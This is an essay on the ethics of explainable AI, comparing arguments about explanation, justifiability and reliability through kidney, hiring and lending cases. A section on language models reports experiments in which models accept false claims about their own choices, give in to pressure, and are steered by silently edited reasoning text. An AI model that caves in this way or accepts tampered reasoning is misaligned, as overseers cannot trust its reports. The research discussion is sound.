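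For ideals, people need to evaluate the considerations behind the output, so an explanation seems more useful. Robbins replies that post hoc methods can't supply those considerations. A lender's model will probably not have race among its inputs, but it may reconstruct race from addresses, names or combinations of facts that no one would recognise as a proxy. He compares using a post hoc method to asking an outside committee to guess why a hiring committee chose someone, without speaking to its members. He also compares an explanation to a translation that nobody can check because nobody knows the original language.

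The comparison with translation goes too far. Researchers can check an explanation by changing an input, or an activation inside the network, and observing the effect, even if they can't put everything the model computes into words. Many models used to make decisions about people also have inputs with ordinary names, such as income or waiting time, unlike the pixels of a photograph.

The argument from proxies is stronger. It shows that no list of innocent-looking inputs can prove a model free of discrimination, but an explanation can still reveal discrimination. If a test confirms that changing an applicant's surname turns a refusal into an offer, the bank can no longer claim to have treated her fairly, however many other proxies remain hidden. One bad reason can be enough to defeat a justification, whereas an explanation that reveals no bad reasons may have missed some. Robbins's arguments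 support a warning against treating explanations as proof of fairness, but not his conclusion that they have no ethical value.

### Whether known reasons make machine learning unnecessary

In 2019 Robbins had already proposed a different remedy for opaque decisions. He argued that whether a decision needs an explanation depends on the harm it may do, not on who or what makes it. He thought people should work out which decisions need explanations and not use machine learning for those. A bank would then automate its loan decisions only with rules that people had written, while a hospital could use an opaque classifier to examine moles, since doctors don't have to explain that judgement either.

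Alpsancar, Matzner and Philippi (2024), in *Unpacking the Purposes of Explainable AI*, agree that not every AI system has to be explainable, but they doubt that decisions can be sorted in this way. They argue that the need for an explanation depends on the people and the setting as well as the decision. Refusing a patient a kidney may need little explanation if she had to withdraw because of an infection, but a great deal if she suspects that her address counted against her.

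Robbins supports his proposal with what he calls a catch-22. Suppose a bank's model rejects someone, and the explanation given is that he is short and lives in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin. A loan officer can see that these are terrible reasons and overrule the model. If the model instead accepts an applicant because her debts are low and her income is high relative to her rent, the officer can approve the loan. In both cases the explanation is useful only because the officer already knows which considerations are acceptable. But if the officer knows that, Robbins argues, a programmer can write the acceptable considerations into an ordinary program, and the bank doesn't need machine learning.

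The officer can rule out height without knowing everything that legitimately predicts repayment, so she doesn't need the complete list of acceptable considerations that the argument assumes. A model may also reveal considerations nobody had thought of. Robbins discusses a diagnostic system that relies on the colour of a patient's eyes. Doctors couldn't immediately say whether this was acceptable, but they could test whether eye colour indicates the disease and, if it does, add it to their written rules. That advice is sensible, but it implies that machine learning was useful for finding the rule.

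Babic and colleagues also reply that people may know all the acceptable considerations without knowing how much each should count. A law school might agree to consider only applicants' college grades and entrance exam scores, and still need a model to find the combination that best identifies talented students. This rebuts Robbins's claim that machine learning would be redundant. It is a weaker defense of black boxes, since a model with two learned weights is as easy to read as FICO's score.

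The reply also depends on agreement about what the weights are for. The law school can look at how earlier students performed and choose the weights that would have best predicted their performance. The kidney hospital has no comparable record of how much a long wait ought to count against a high expected benefit. A model trained to predict how long transplants last would award points for waiting time only to the extent that it predicted success. If long waits leave patients weaker, the model would deduct points for them, the opposite of what people intend when they say those who have waited longest deserve priority. A model trained on doctors' past choices would reproduce the weights those doctors used, including any that were unfair. The hospital can use data to find out how a given set of weights would affect patients, but it has to choose the 40 points for a long wait on moral grounds.

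## Whether the person who decides needs the system's reasons

Suppose the hospital's model only makes recommendations, and a doctor signs every offer and refusal. She sees that the kidney patient scored 70, but nobody has shown her the formula, so she signs the refusal without knowing that the patient lost 20 points because of her district. If that deduction was unjust, it isn't clear that we can blame the doctor for it. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people in her position often need an explanation of the recommendation, because otherwise there may be nobody to hold responsible. Their argument has four premises:

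1. If a decision made with the help of an AI system wrongs someone, there should be a person whom others can properly hold responsible for it.
2. Often this has to be a person who sees the system's recommendation and then makes the individual decision herself.
3. People are directly responsible for a wrong only if they are in a position to know that they are committing it.
4. Someone who follows an unexplained recommendation is often not in that position.

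### Why somebody has to be responsible

In their main example, a woman called April applies for a job and Herbert is the hiring manager. If Herbert rejects April because she is a Black woman, she can rightly blame him. But if his company uses a fully automated system that ranks her last for the same reason, no person has rejected her, so there may be nobody to blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a term from a 2004 article by Andreas Matthias.

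Baum and colleagues give two motives for closing the gap. A manager who can expect blame has an incentive to be careful, and April should be able to demand an apology from someone. They compare her with Berta, who was harmed by a natural disaster. Berta has nobody to blame, but people built and installed the system that harmed April, so it seems wrong that April should have nobody to blame either.

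April could try to blame those people. But several companies may have contributed to the system, and perhaps none of them could have foreseen her ranking. Developers often can't test for bias against a group because their data don't record who belongs to it. The system might also treat a few applicants unfairly even if it is the least biased one anyone could build, in which case its makers did nothing wrong. Baum and colleagues therefore want a human decision-maker in most high-stakes cases. They accept a responsibility gap where a human would have no time to decide, as in some driverless cars, or where little is at stake, as in film recommendations.

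If Herbert makes the final decision, April can easily find someone to blame, but that doesn't make it fair to blame him. A woman who turns on a light and, through a fault nobody could have foreseen, electrocutes her neighbour is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution. She knew that she was turning on the light but not that she was electrocuting anyone. Similarly, if Herbert follows the recommendation of an accredited system and has good reason to think it unbiased, he knows that he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her. An explanation that mentioned her race would put him in a position to know this.

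Herbert's excuse holds only to the extent that his trust in the accreditation was reasonable. A manager who has read about the American health-care algorithm that favoured white patients can hardly claim he had no reason to check. April could then blame him for carelessness, even if he never learned why the system ranked her so low. So Herbert can be responsible without having an explanation, although an explanation would give him a chance to treat her fairly.

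### When Herbert and the system disagree

In a second version of the case, Herbert has read the applications himself and counts April among the best three. She has more relevant experience than most applicants, earned excellent grades at Yale, speaks a useful foreign language and has worked abroad. The system ranks her in the top ten but not the top three. Herbert's reasons are good but not conclusive, so he is willing to change his mind. The system may be biased against Black women, or it may have found a pattern he missed, for instance that people with this combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs.

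Without an explanation, he can't tell which of these is true. Baum and colleagues conclude that it would be arbitrary either to keep April in the running or to drop her. He might wrong her by dropping her or harm the company by keeping her.

Disagreements of this kind may be rare, but Baum and colleagues reply that they are the cases in which a recommendation can improve Herbert's decision. If he follows the system only when it agrees with him, the company gains nothing by having both. The case also bears on Robbins's catch-22, according to which anyone who can use an explanation doesn't need machine learning. Herbert knows that a high risk of leaving is an acceptable consideration, but he didn't know that April's qualifications indicated such a risk.

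### What counts as a system's reason

Baum and colleagues want Herbert to have an explanation that states the system's motivating reasons. Strictly speaking, neither a hiring system nor the kidney model has any. Baum and colleagues therefore use a "functional" notion, on which a system's motivating reasons are the pieces of information that play a certain role in determining its output, whether or not the system is aware of them.

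Herbert needs to see what the system relied on so that he can compare it with the facts and with his own view of what matters. Normative reasons alone would not show him this, even though he wants to know whether April really should get the job. If the system ranks April low because a file wrongly states that she has no experience, a list of facts that truly count against her would omit the error.

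Herbert also has to know how the system used each piece of information. Baum and colleagues imagine that April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. Because of the bribe, the system gives April no credit for her Yale degree and also treats the bribe as evidence of poor character. Herbert, who has few scruples himself, wouldn't credit the degree either, but he thinks that a rich, well-connected family would be good for the company. He accepts the facts the system used but wouldn't count the bribe against her. A counterfactual explanation would only show him that the system would have recommended April without the bribe. He couldn't tell from this whether the bribe had cancelled a point in her favour, counted against her, or both.

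The kidney formula shows that feature attributions have the same weakness. In the formula, poor follow-up only reduces the value of a high expected benefit, from 30 points to 10. But against a baseline of zeros, the patient's Shapley value for poor follow-up is −10, which looks like a separate penalty. A doctor might accept that poor follow-up makes a transplant less worthwhile but reject the idea that patients from badly served districts deserve less. The doctor can't tell from the −10 which of these ideas she would be endorsing.

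### Track records, proxies and false explanations

Herbert could settle the disagreement by asking who is usually right. Let a be the probability that the system is right about whether an applicant belongs in the top three, and b the probability that Herbert is. If their errors are independent, the probability that the system is right when they disagree is

a(1 − b) / [a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)].

Suppose a hiring system is right 90% of the time and Herbert, who makes the decision, is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent and only one of them is right, there is about a 79% chance that it is the system, so it wouldn't be arbitrary for Herbert to follow it. Baum and colleagues accept this, but point out that the two track records may be equally good, in which case the chance is one half. They add that it can be hard to establish a track record for hiring at all.

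Even an excellent track record would not solve the problem in the first version of the case. A system that judges 90% of applicants correctly could still make most of its mistakes about Black women. Herbert would have a good reason to follow it, but he wouldn't know whether he was discriminating against April.

The system's explanation might mention only proxies for race, such as April's university, hobbies and postcode. Baum and colleagues think this could still alert Herbert to possible discrimination, since he may know that the university is historically Black and that most people in the neighbourhood are too. He can then check how the system rated similar applicants with other postcodes. He may not recognise every proxy, but Baum and colleagues claim only that explanations make the knowledge condition easier to meet.

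It is harder to say how accurate the explanation has to be. Baum and colleagues require it to cite information that actually contributed to the recommendation, but they also allow approximations in the style of LIME, noting that people simplify too when they explain their own actions. Some simplifications would defeat the purpose, however. Peters imagines a model that relies on ethnicity to predict whether prisoners will reoffend, but whose explanation cites age because the two are correlated in the data. An explanation like that would give Herbert a written excuse without making him any more aware of the discrimination.

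He could try to avoid the problem by adopting the stated reason as his own. If the stated reason is that April lacks experience, he can check whether this is true and decide whether it justifies rejecting her, regardless of what actually produced the system's ranking. But he must then apply the same standard to everyone. If he checks the experience only of people the system ranked low, he may miss the same gap in a white applicant's experience, and the system's bias will still affect whose experience he checks.

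### Explanation as a means of control

Brand and Nannini (2023) argue in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?* that a person acts as an agent only if she knows and endorses the reasons for what she does. A bank employee who approves a loan because the applicant earns enough to repay her debts exercises judgement. If he approves it only because the system recommended it, they say he has become the system's instrument. If he can see what the system relied on, he can adopt those considerations as his own reasons, or reject the recommendation if they are bad reasons.

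In a separate article, Joshua Brand connects this to meaningful human control, the idea that people should remain in charge of what AI systems do in morally important matters. He argues that explanations allow people to justify a course of action, that being able to justify it makes them responsible, and that their responsibility amounts to meaningful control.

The claim that following an unexplained recommendation makes someone an instrument seems too strong. Patients take medicines on a doctor's advice without understanding the chemistry, and most of us don't think they have given up their agency. That a system is usually right can be a good reason to follow it. But if April asked Herbert what was wrong with her application, that would not be much of an answer. He would need the explanation to give her reasons about her own case.

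Having the reasons may not settle the decision either. Atay Kozlovski argues that writers on meaningful human control have neglected cases in which the reasons, once weighed, don't favour any single option. Herbert might understand all the reasons for and against April and a rival and still have to choose between them. He would at least know what he was choosing between, which he didn't when the system gave him only a ranking.

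### The argument that people are equally opaque

All of this assumes that a human decision-maker could give April the real reasons for rejecting her. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, doubt that people meet this standard. Intuition and first impressions influence who gets a loan or parole, and people often invent respectable reasons afterwards without realising it. Zerilli and colleagues would give people a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions, but they object to rules that require more insight into an algorithm than anyone could get into a judge or a loan officer.

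Zerilli and colleagues illustrate the kind of explanation we normally accept with a woman called Mary, who stays home on Saturday night because she spent too much last week and is saving for a house. We accept this explanation without asking about her neurons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term "intentional stance" for explaining behaviour by what someone believes and wants. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of algorithms should be of a similar kind, and that stricter demands could keep useful systems out of medicine and law. Buckner, in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, also thinks critics of neural networks judge them by standards that people don't meet.

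*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports the best-known evidence for human opacity, an experiment with swapped photographs of faces. In the experiment, 120 people looked at fifteen pairs of photographs of women and chose the more attractive woman in each pair. In three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to swap the chosen photograph for the other one before asking participants why they had chosen it. Participants had two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to choose, and some saw pairs of faces that were much less alike than the pairs other participants saw.

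In 354 manipulated trials, participants noticed the swap immediately in only 46, or 13%. Including swaps they mentioned later, they noticed no more than 26%. They noticed somewhat more when they had unlimited time, but not when the faces were dissimilar. Three raters, who didn't know which explanations followed a swap, found those explanations just as detailed, emotional and confident as the others. One participant who had chosen a blonde woman said he had picked her for her dark hair. Johansson and colleagues call this effect choice blindness. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, also found it for jam and tea, where participants noticed no more than a third of the swaps.

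Choosing between jams isn't much like choosing between job applicants, but a newer experiment comes closer. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI-written answers and explain why. They noticed only 9% of 200 swaps. People seem to notice more swaps when they have firm views. Wu cites a study of moral and political attitudes in which participants noticed between a third and a half of the swaps.

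These experiments show that people can sincerely defend choices they didn't make, but not that people are usually wrong about why they made the choices they did. Some of Johansson and colleagues' participants gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally chosen. An older experiment that Wu describes is stronger evidence that people misidentify the reasons for their own choices. Shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. When asked why, they mentioned supposed differences in the stockings, and nobody mentioned position.

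Even if people and machines are equally opaque, it doesn't follow that we should ask no more of machines than of people. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, identifies this step as a separate premise of the argument and rejects it. If neither loan officers nor lending models reveal the real basis for their decisions, applicants have reason to complain about both. A biased model may also affect more people than one manager's hidden prejudice, because it may rank applicants for hundreds of companies. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend higher standards of transparency for algorithms in some situations.

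### Whether stating a reason binds the one who states it

Peters disputes the claim that people and machines are equally opaque. Once people give a reason for a decision, they tend to make later decisions for that reason, as his example of the manager suggested. He calls this the regulative function of giving reasons. The output of a separate explanation system has no such function. If its output lists age as the reason when the model uses ethnicity, the explanation will stay wrong until a programmer corrects the system.

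He finds support in later choice-blindness experiments. When participants saw the same pairs of faces again, they tended to choose the one they had been tricked into defending. In a study of political opinions, people who had unknowingly defended the opposite of their own view still leaned towards that opposing view a week later, especially if they had given reasons. Stating a reason evidently affects what people do next, but in these experiments it made them more likely to keep a view they had acquired by mistake. It therefore made them more predictable without improving their reasons.

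Peters also argues that we would hear more complaints about inconsistency if people didn't keep to their stated reasons. This argument is weak for hiring, where April sees only her own rejection and can't know what Herbert told the next applicant. It is more convincing for judges, whose reasons are public and whose decisions others can compare. If Herbert's explanation of April's rejection was false, nothing he does later will make it true. She can hold him to his stated reason only if she can find out how he treats other people.

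Peters worries that if a machine's explanations sound like human reasons, people will expect this kind of commitment from it. He admits that he knew of no experiment comparing how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions. He claims that human explanations are sometimes better, which is enough to answer the view that they never are.

### Models that write their reasons first

The systems Peters discussed in 2022 produced an output, and a second system then explained it. He thought there was a good reason to keep the two systems apart, because a complex model controlled by a simple explanation would lose the complexity that made it accurate. A language model that writes a chain of thought before it answers doesn't fit this description, because its stated reasons can affect what it does, at least within one conversation.

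Wu tested something close to this by adapting the choice-blindness experiment for fifteen language models. Each model compared two AI-written answers, chose one and gave its reasons. The experimenter then thanked it for choosing the other one and asked it to elaborate. Nine models almost always objected, accepting the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, while the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33%. Wu then repeated the test with first replies that contained only the choice. Without the written reasons, four models accepted the false statement significantly more often, and the rate for DeepSeek-R1 rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models almost always objected with or without the reasons.

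Written reasons therefore do help some models stand by a choice, but they offered little protection against pressure. When the experimenter described the choice correctly but pressed the model to change it, the median rate of giving in across thirteen models was 91.4%. A manager who dropped his reasons whenever someone objected would not be bound by them in Peters's sense. In addition, Wu tested whether a model stands by one choice, but Peters's argument depends on whether it applies the same reason to the next case.

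A model may also keep an earlier answer regardless of the reasons for it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a language model was biased towards keeping its earlier answer when it could see that answer. When the researchers attributed the answer to another model, the bias disappeared, and the model changed its answer in 33.2% of cases when it could see the earlier one and 31.3% when it couldn't. The bias seems to have depended on whose answer it was, which looks more like stubbornness than commitment to a principle.

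Models also don't reliably detect when someone else has changed what they wrote. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) replaced a word in the output of 19 models and let them continue. Depending on the model, between 1% and 46% of replies pointed out that something was wrong, and almost none stated that a word had been replaced. Between 62% and 97% were derailed by the change. The text clearly influenced what came next, even when the model hadn't written all of it. Someone who can edit a model's stated reasons may therefore be able to steer its decision without the model flagging the edit.

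Even this limited constraint disappears across separate conversations. GPT-5.2 didn't keep to its principle against active measures when Mayne and colleagues changed the car dilemma. Training can have a more lasting effect. Gurnee and colleagues made Claude Haiku 4.5's reports more honest by training it to write ethical reflections. This is the closest machine counterpart to the regulation Peters describes, but the developers chose the reflections and did the training, so the commitment was theirs.

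Herbert's company could save the reasons from each decision and give them to the model when it assesses the next applicant. The company would still have to test whether the model followed them, and someone would have to decide what to do when an old reason turned out to be bad. If the company told April that it had rejected her for lack of experience and then hired someone with less, she could fairly blame the people who ran the process for not sticking to the reason they gave her.

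## Whether a decision can be justified without being explained

Herbert could give April a good reason for rejecting her without learning how the system ranked her. In two articles from 2026, philosophers argue that a good reason is what matters, so people can justify a decision even if nobody can explain how the system reached it. Julian Savulescu co-wrote both articles, which call this "justifiability" but differ over who should come up with the reasons. Babic and colleagues leave this to people, while Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) imagine a second AI model producing arguments for the first model's output and people judging those arguments.

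### Reasons that people supply

Babic and colleagues point out that people have trusted paracetamol for decades, although researchers still don't fully understand how it relieves pain. People trust it because of clinical trials and the agencies that review them, and they would stop if they thought those agencies had no interest in patients' safety. So people can reasonably trust something they don't understand. Understanding how something works also isn't enough reason to trust it, as the organ algorithm that penalises drivers of red sports cars shows.

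The paracetamol example works best for predictions, because a track record can't show that a kidney went to the right patient. Babic and colleagues therefore ask for more than a good track record. They favour an account in which a system is justifiable if there is an acceptable ethical case for how its use distributes expected benefits and harms. That case may rest on the results, the process or both.

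They compare making this case to arguing before an appeal court. An American appeal judge usually accepts the facts as the trial court found them and asks whether the trial judge made a legal error. Suppose a judge has to decide whether the "navigable waters" in the Clean Water Act include wetlands. Her interpretation that they do is persuasive if, for example, wetlands are generally connected to rivers, or there is evidence that the law's drafters meant to include them. Whether she personally wants to protect wetlands doesn't matter.

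Courts can ignore motives partly because other rules deal with them. A judge with a personal stake in a case is supposed to step aside before hearing it. A hospital that ignores what determines its model's outputs needs a comparable safeguard.

Tom, the Black patient, is in 57th place, behind fifty older and sicker white patients. To justify that ranking, the hospital would compare his need for a kidney, his chance of a successful transplant, his ability to cope with surgery and the healthy years he could expect to gain with those of the patients ahead of him. Several of these comparisons would favour Tom. Babic and colleagues add that we may hold that race must never be a factor in the ranking, whatever the consequences.

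This last commitment is hard to reconcile with their claim that explanations are unnecessary. If part of the hospital's justification is that race played no role, the hospital has to check whether that is true, which requires finding out what produced the ranking.

Unequal results can also need explaining. In their flu example, a health service treats the sickest patients first and finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as white patients. If the white patients are sicker, the rule may still be defensible. If doctors more often miss serious illness in Black patients, the service isn't following its own rule. Someone has to explain the difference to find out which is true, though the cause may be how doctors measure illness rather than something inside a model.

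Babic and colleagues doubt that anyone should automate this kind of reasoning, at least for now. Facts about the world don't determine which ethical principle to adopt, and we have no "moral microscope" for observing moral facts. A model might work out what most people believe, but the majority can be wrong. Slavery, for example, would have been wrong even if everyone had supported it. So they criticise the Moral Machine project, in which people played a game about whom a self-driving car should save and researchers drew moral conclusions from the most common choices. They would rather compare public opinion with moral principles and revise each in light of the other until the two are consistent.

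These are good reasons not to treat a survey, or a model trained on one, as a moral authority. They don't rule out using a model to draft an argument that people then accept or reject.

### Reasons that a second model supplies

Muralidharan and Savulescu imagine a system they call "Justifiable AI". A black-box model makes a recommendation, and a second model, trained on the relevant subject and on moral philosophy, writes an argument that the recommendation is correct. The argument gives normative reasons directly and need not describe how the first model reached its output. Baum and colleagues instead want a second system to report what the first one relied on.

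On their account, a decision is correct if it meets the standards for decisions of its kind. A treatment, for instance, should serve the patient's interests or fit her priorities. The second model should identify the facts that make the decision meet those standards.

The main example is Dave, who has late-stage cancer and a few months to live. Chemotherapy and radiotherapy might give him a few more years, but they would probably take away his appetite and cause mouth ulcers. Dave comes from a culture in which food is central, and he sees little point in living if he can't enjoy it with his community. Palliative care therefore suits him better, although he doesn't see this clearly. His doctor, Susan, is inclined to recommend chemotherapy. The AI system recommends palliative care, partly because of Dave's ethnicity, which correlates with his preferences and his susceptibility to side effects.

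Susan knows that the system is more reliable than she is, but this doesn't settle what she should do. She checks her reasoning and finds no mistake, but she can't tell whether there is none, in which case the system is probably wrong, or whether she has overlooked one, in which case it is probably right. An explanation that mentioned Dave's ethnicity might lead both of them to reject good advice, whereas an argument that mentioned what food means to him would show her what she had missed, even though she had typed his background into the notes herself.

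The example is convincing about what Susan needs, but it stipulates that Dave cares about food. Another patient of the same ethnicity might not, and the second model could produce the same argument for him. Learning that ethnicity had influenced the recommendation would then help the doctor avoid assuming that he shared the preferences common in his group. In both cases the doctor should ask the patient, using the argument to decide what to ask about and the explanation to understand why she needs to ask.

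Muralidharan and Savulescu make a similar point about the health-care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. Knowing that it predicted spending doesn't tell us whether it distributed help correctly until we decide what the help is for. If help should go to those in greatest need, the algorithm was unfair to Black patients, but if it should go to those who would benefit most, spending might conceivably have been a reasonable proxy.

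They go further and claim that justifiability makes transparency unnecessary, because justifiability serves every purpose people want transparency for at least as well. The purposes they discuss are fairness, planning, trust and the ability to challenge decisions.

### Good reasons for unfair decisions

The most serious objection to their argument concerns fairness, and they raise it themselves. Sam, a Black man with a credit score of 680, applies for a loan. The bank's model is racist and turns him down, and the second model's explanation is that his score is below 720. The bank refuses similar white applicants only if their score is below about 660. Either threshold would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, since banks may differ in how much risk they accept. A banker who looks at one case at a time may therefore approve every decision without noticing the discrimination.

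Muralidharan and Savulescu reply that explaining the model wouldn't solve this, because a single explanation can't reveal a double standard. The bank has to audit many decisions and check whether the reasons it gave are consistent. The reasons here, 720 for Sam and 660 for a white applicant, are plainly inconsistent. This is a good reply, but it assumes that the second model's reasons are precise enough to compare. The model might instead reject one Black applicant for his score, another for a short employment history and a third for his debts. An auditor would then have to compare the reasons for refusals and also apply each standard to the white applicants the bank accepted.

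They also argue that a model's use of race wouldn't prove that the procedure was unfair. They cite evidence that Black Americans hold less diverse, lower-yield investments than white Americans, even after adjusting for income and education. A lender can't observe how a first-time investor will behave, so race may improve its forecast of who will repay. They conclude that if the likelihood of repayment is a fair criterion, a fair procedure may rely on race to some degree, even if the resulting distribution of loans is unjust. A bank would have to reject this conclusion if it held that race must never enter into a decision, a commitment Babic and colleagues mention for organs. To honour that commitment, it would also have to find out what its model uses.

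In another example, a bank refuses everyone whose score is below 700, including an Indian applicant called Shyam, who has 680. Suppose the banker uses a model whose stated standard is 700 but which actually applies 710 to Indian applicants, and that by chance no Indian applicant scores between 700 and 710. Muralidharan and Savulescu consider the bank's decisions fair, because the banker applied 700 to everyone. If an Indian applicant scored 705, the banker could see that a refusal contradicted the stated standard and overrule the model.

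This defence depends on the banker checking the justifications. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua that Buijsman describes, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with the help of an AI system. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate spent less time on the task and did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate. A banker who has read hundreds of sensible justifications may likewise check the next one less carefully.

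Their argument about planning also relies on the banker. If the model penalises Sam for being Black, knowing this doesn't help him get a loan, because he can't change his race. If the banker follows only reasonable standards, Sam can improve his chances by keeping a good credit score and a steady job. That is better for Sam, but only if the banker overrules the model whenever it departs from those standards. If she usually follows its recommendations, Sam needs to know what the model responds to, even if only to complain about it.

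Muralidharan and Savulescu also deny that the role of Dave's ethnicity gives him grounds to challenge the recommendation, since palliative care is still best for him. They say that changing his priorities after learning about it would be as arbitrary as changing them because of a coin toss. But people also want to know how an output was produced so that they can correct mistakes. Suppose the kidney hospital had recorded the wrong district for the patient who scored 70, and her score should have been 90 because follow-up care in her real district is good. If a second model were used to defend the refusal, its defence might be that other patients had waited longer, which would give her no reason to ask about her district. A list of the inputs would let her find the error and correct it.

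### Whether people can spot a false argument

A second model writes an argument whether or not the first model is right, so it may persuade people to accept a mistake. Muralidharan and Savulescu discuss this using two systems. System A is right 99% of the time and gives no reasons. System B is right 80% of the time and gives arguments for its answers. They argue that when the two disagree, B's argument might reveal one of A's rare mistakes, for instance by pointing to decisive evidence against A's answer, even though it seems obvious that we should follow A.

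That can happen, but the argument has to be very good. If a question has only two possible answers and the systems' errors are independent, the formula used for Herbert and the hiring system shows that A is right in about 96% of their disagreements. Suppose a doctor is convinced by B's argument whenever B is right. She should follow B when its argument convinces her only if she is convinced in fewer than about 4% of the disagreements in which B is wrong. If she is convinced in one in five of them, B is right in only about 17% of all the disagreements in which its argument convinces her.

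She could do that well if B's argument relied on something she can check, such as an allergy in the patient's file. It would be much harder if the argument were about how to weigh a long wait against a high expected benefit. Experiments can help show how easily written reasons sway people's moral judgments.

Muralidharan and Savulescu offer three replies to the worry about persuasion. First, a good argument can justify a decision even though bad arguments can mislead. Second, developers can make a system reliable as well as justifiable, so that it produces fewer arguments for mistaken decisions. Third, people are better at finding errors in other people's arguments than at producing sound ones, which is why scientists have peer review. The first reply is correct but doesn't help a doctor who can't tell good arguments from bad. The third compares finding errors with avoiding them, so it could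 be true even if people miss most errors.

They also expect false arguments to be detectable, because the second model can defend a wrong decision only by getting a fact wrong or reasoning badly, and an expert may notice. They cite research in which language models invented more facts when asked to defend falsehoods. They therefore claim that justifiability makes decisions more reliable, and so gives people a reason for trust that transparency doesn't.

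This only works if the arguments for a wrong decision must contain an error. Sam's case is a counterexample, because there are good arguments for a threshold of 720 and for one of 660. The second model can therefore defend either a refusal or an offer at 680 without making a mistake. Many ways of ranking patients for kidneys can also be defended without error. Before relying on the second model, the hospital could ask it to defend the opposite decision. If the two arguments are equally good, neither gives the hospital much reason to prefer the first model's decision.

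### Whether reliability is enough

Other philosophers consider the second model unnecessary. Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that the reliability of medical AI gives people reason to trust its results. Buijsman explains that reliability in their sense depends partly on how people specified, coded and maintained the system. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine often lacks a theoretical understanding of diseases and of why treatments work, so demanding one from AI is unreasonable. If a hospital chooses a less accurate system because it is easier to explain, some patients' diseases will go undiagnosed.

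London's argument is strong where everyone agrees on what a correct output is. If a system misses a patient's tumour that a better one would have detected, an explanation of the error is of little use to the patient. But *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes justified belief from ethical justification, so Durán and Jongsma's main claim wouldn't by itself establish that doctors may use a black-box system. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma list as one of their commentators' main worries that reliability may be necessary but not sufficient for trust.

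Muralidharan and Savulescu give an example of what may be missing. At a parole hearing, showing that a psychiatrist is extremely good at predicting who will reoffend isn't enough. A prisoner who is denied parole wants to know how it could be true that she is still dangerous. If the board releases her, the public may want to know how it could be true that she is no longer dangerous.

Buijsman objects that accuracy isn't enough even for someone who cares only about results, because people usually make the final decision. He cites an experiment in which Schemmer and colleagues asked people to identify deceptive hotel reviews with the help of a system that was 86% accurate. People were right 55.5% of the time without the system and 53.9% with it, because they stuck to their first answer 72% of the time when the system disagreed with them. Unlike the recruiters, who relied on their system too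 much, these participants relied on theirs too little. In both experiments, the system's accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of the decisions.

This doesn't show that explanations would have helped. Buijsman acknowledges that the usual feature attributions and counterfactuals have brought little or no improvement in such experiments, though he cites a few studies in which explanations designed for the task reduced overreliance. He also admits that his argument from results gives no reason to reject an opaque system if it still leads to better decisions once people use it.

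Another objection to the reliability view applies even if the results are perfect. Buijsman reports Seth Lazar's argument that AI systems create and strengthen power over people, which needs legitimate authority as well as good results. Meyerson and Mackenzie's demand that defendants get a hearing rests on the same idea. Even a second model that wrote excellent arguments for refusals would give the kidney patient a hearing only if the hospital let her answer them and was prepared to change its decision.

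### Publishing what a system is for

*Transparency as design publicity* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2020) proposes that organisations publish what people need to judge a system as a whole: its goals and why they are worth pursuing, how its designers translated those goals into something a computer can measure, how well the system achieves them, and whether the organisation applies it consistently. None of this requires explaining how the model reached a particular output.

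They illustrate this with a football stadium that plans to use face recognition to identify terrorists at the gate. Its owners would state that they want to prevent attacks without treating people unfairly or disrupting the match too much. The company that sells the system would then have to disclose, for example, that it treats letting in a terrorist as no worse than turning away an innocent fan, and therefore trained the system for overall accuracy. Security experts could immediately object that a system that let everyone in would be almost perfectly accurate, since hardly any fans are terrorists. The company would also have to state what it counts as fair, such as equal error rates across racial groups, and publish the measured rates.

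Design publicity would have helped with the American health-care algorithm, because people could have debated the choice to use predicted cost as the measure of medical need without understanding the model. It would also require the kidney hospital to defend deducting 20 points for poor follow-up and to report how the deduction affected patients from badly served districts.

Loi and colleagues think design publicity can also help justify individual decisions. Following Rawls, they argue that if a system's goals and performance are justifiable and people apply it consistently, the resulting decisions are justified, even those based on wrong predictions. Consistency matters because exceptions can be unjust. In their example, a hospital distributes scarce treatment at random, but a staff member recognises the head physician's son and gives him the treatment. The hospital can't then tell the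 other patients that they had an equal chance.

Buijsman replies that design publicity helps people challenge the system but not the reasoning behind a particular decision. A patient may accept the formula and still suspect that the hospital got her case wrong. Loi and colleagues can answer that some errors are unavoidable, but this justifies only errors that the hospital couldn't reasonably have found and corrected.

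### Which decisions need which kind of justification

Much of this disagreement disappears once we specify the kind of decision. Babic and colleagues themselves see no sense in demanding a justification for every trade an algorithm makes on a financial market. A good track record may be enough there, or for a system that only makes medical forecasts.

Dave's case involves both a prediction and a choice. The system's reliability gives him and Susan reason to believe its predictions about his survival and side effects, and Muralidharan and Savulescu accept that patients often take such predictions on trust. But reliability doesn't show whether a few more years are worth it to him if he can't enjoy food. He needs reasons that fit his own values to decide that, and neither London's argument nor Durán and Jongsma's gives any grounds for withholding them.

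A hospital allocating scarce goods such as kidneys needs a standard it can defend to everyone on the list, and it has to apply that standard consistently. Babic and colleagues, Muralidharan and Savulescu, and Loi and colleagues could all accept this. Reliability can't replace the standard, because people have to decide what the system should do reliably. The three groups would still disagree about who should write the justification and whether the hospital also has to know what its model uses.

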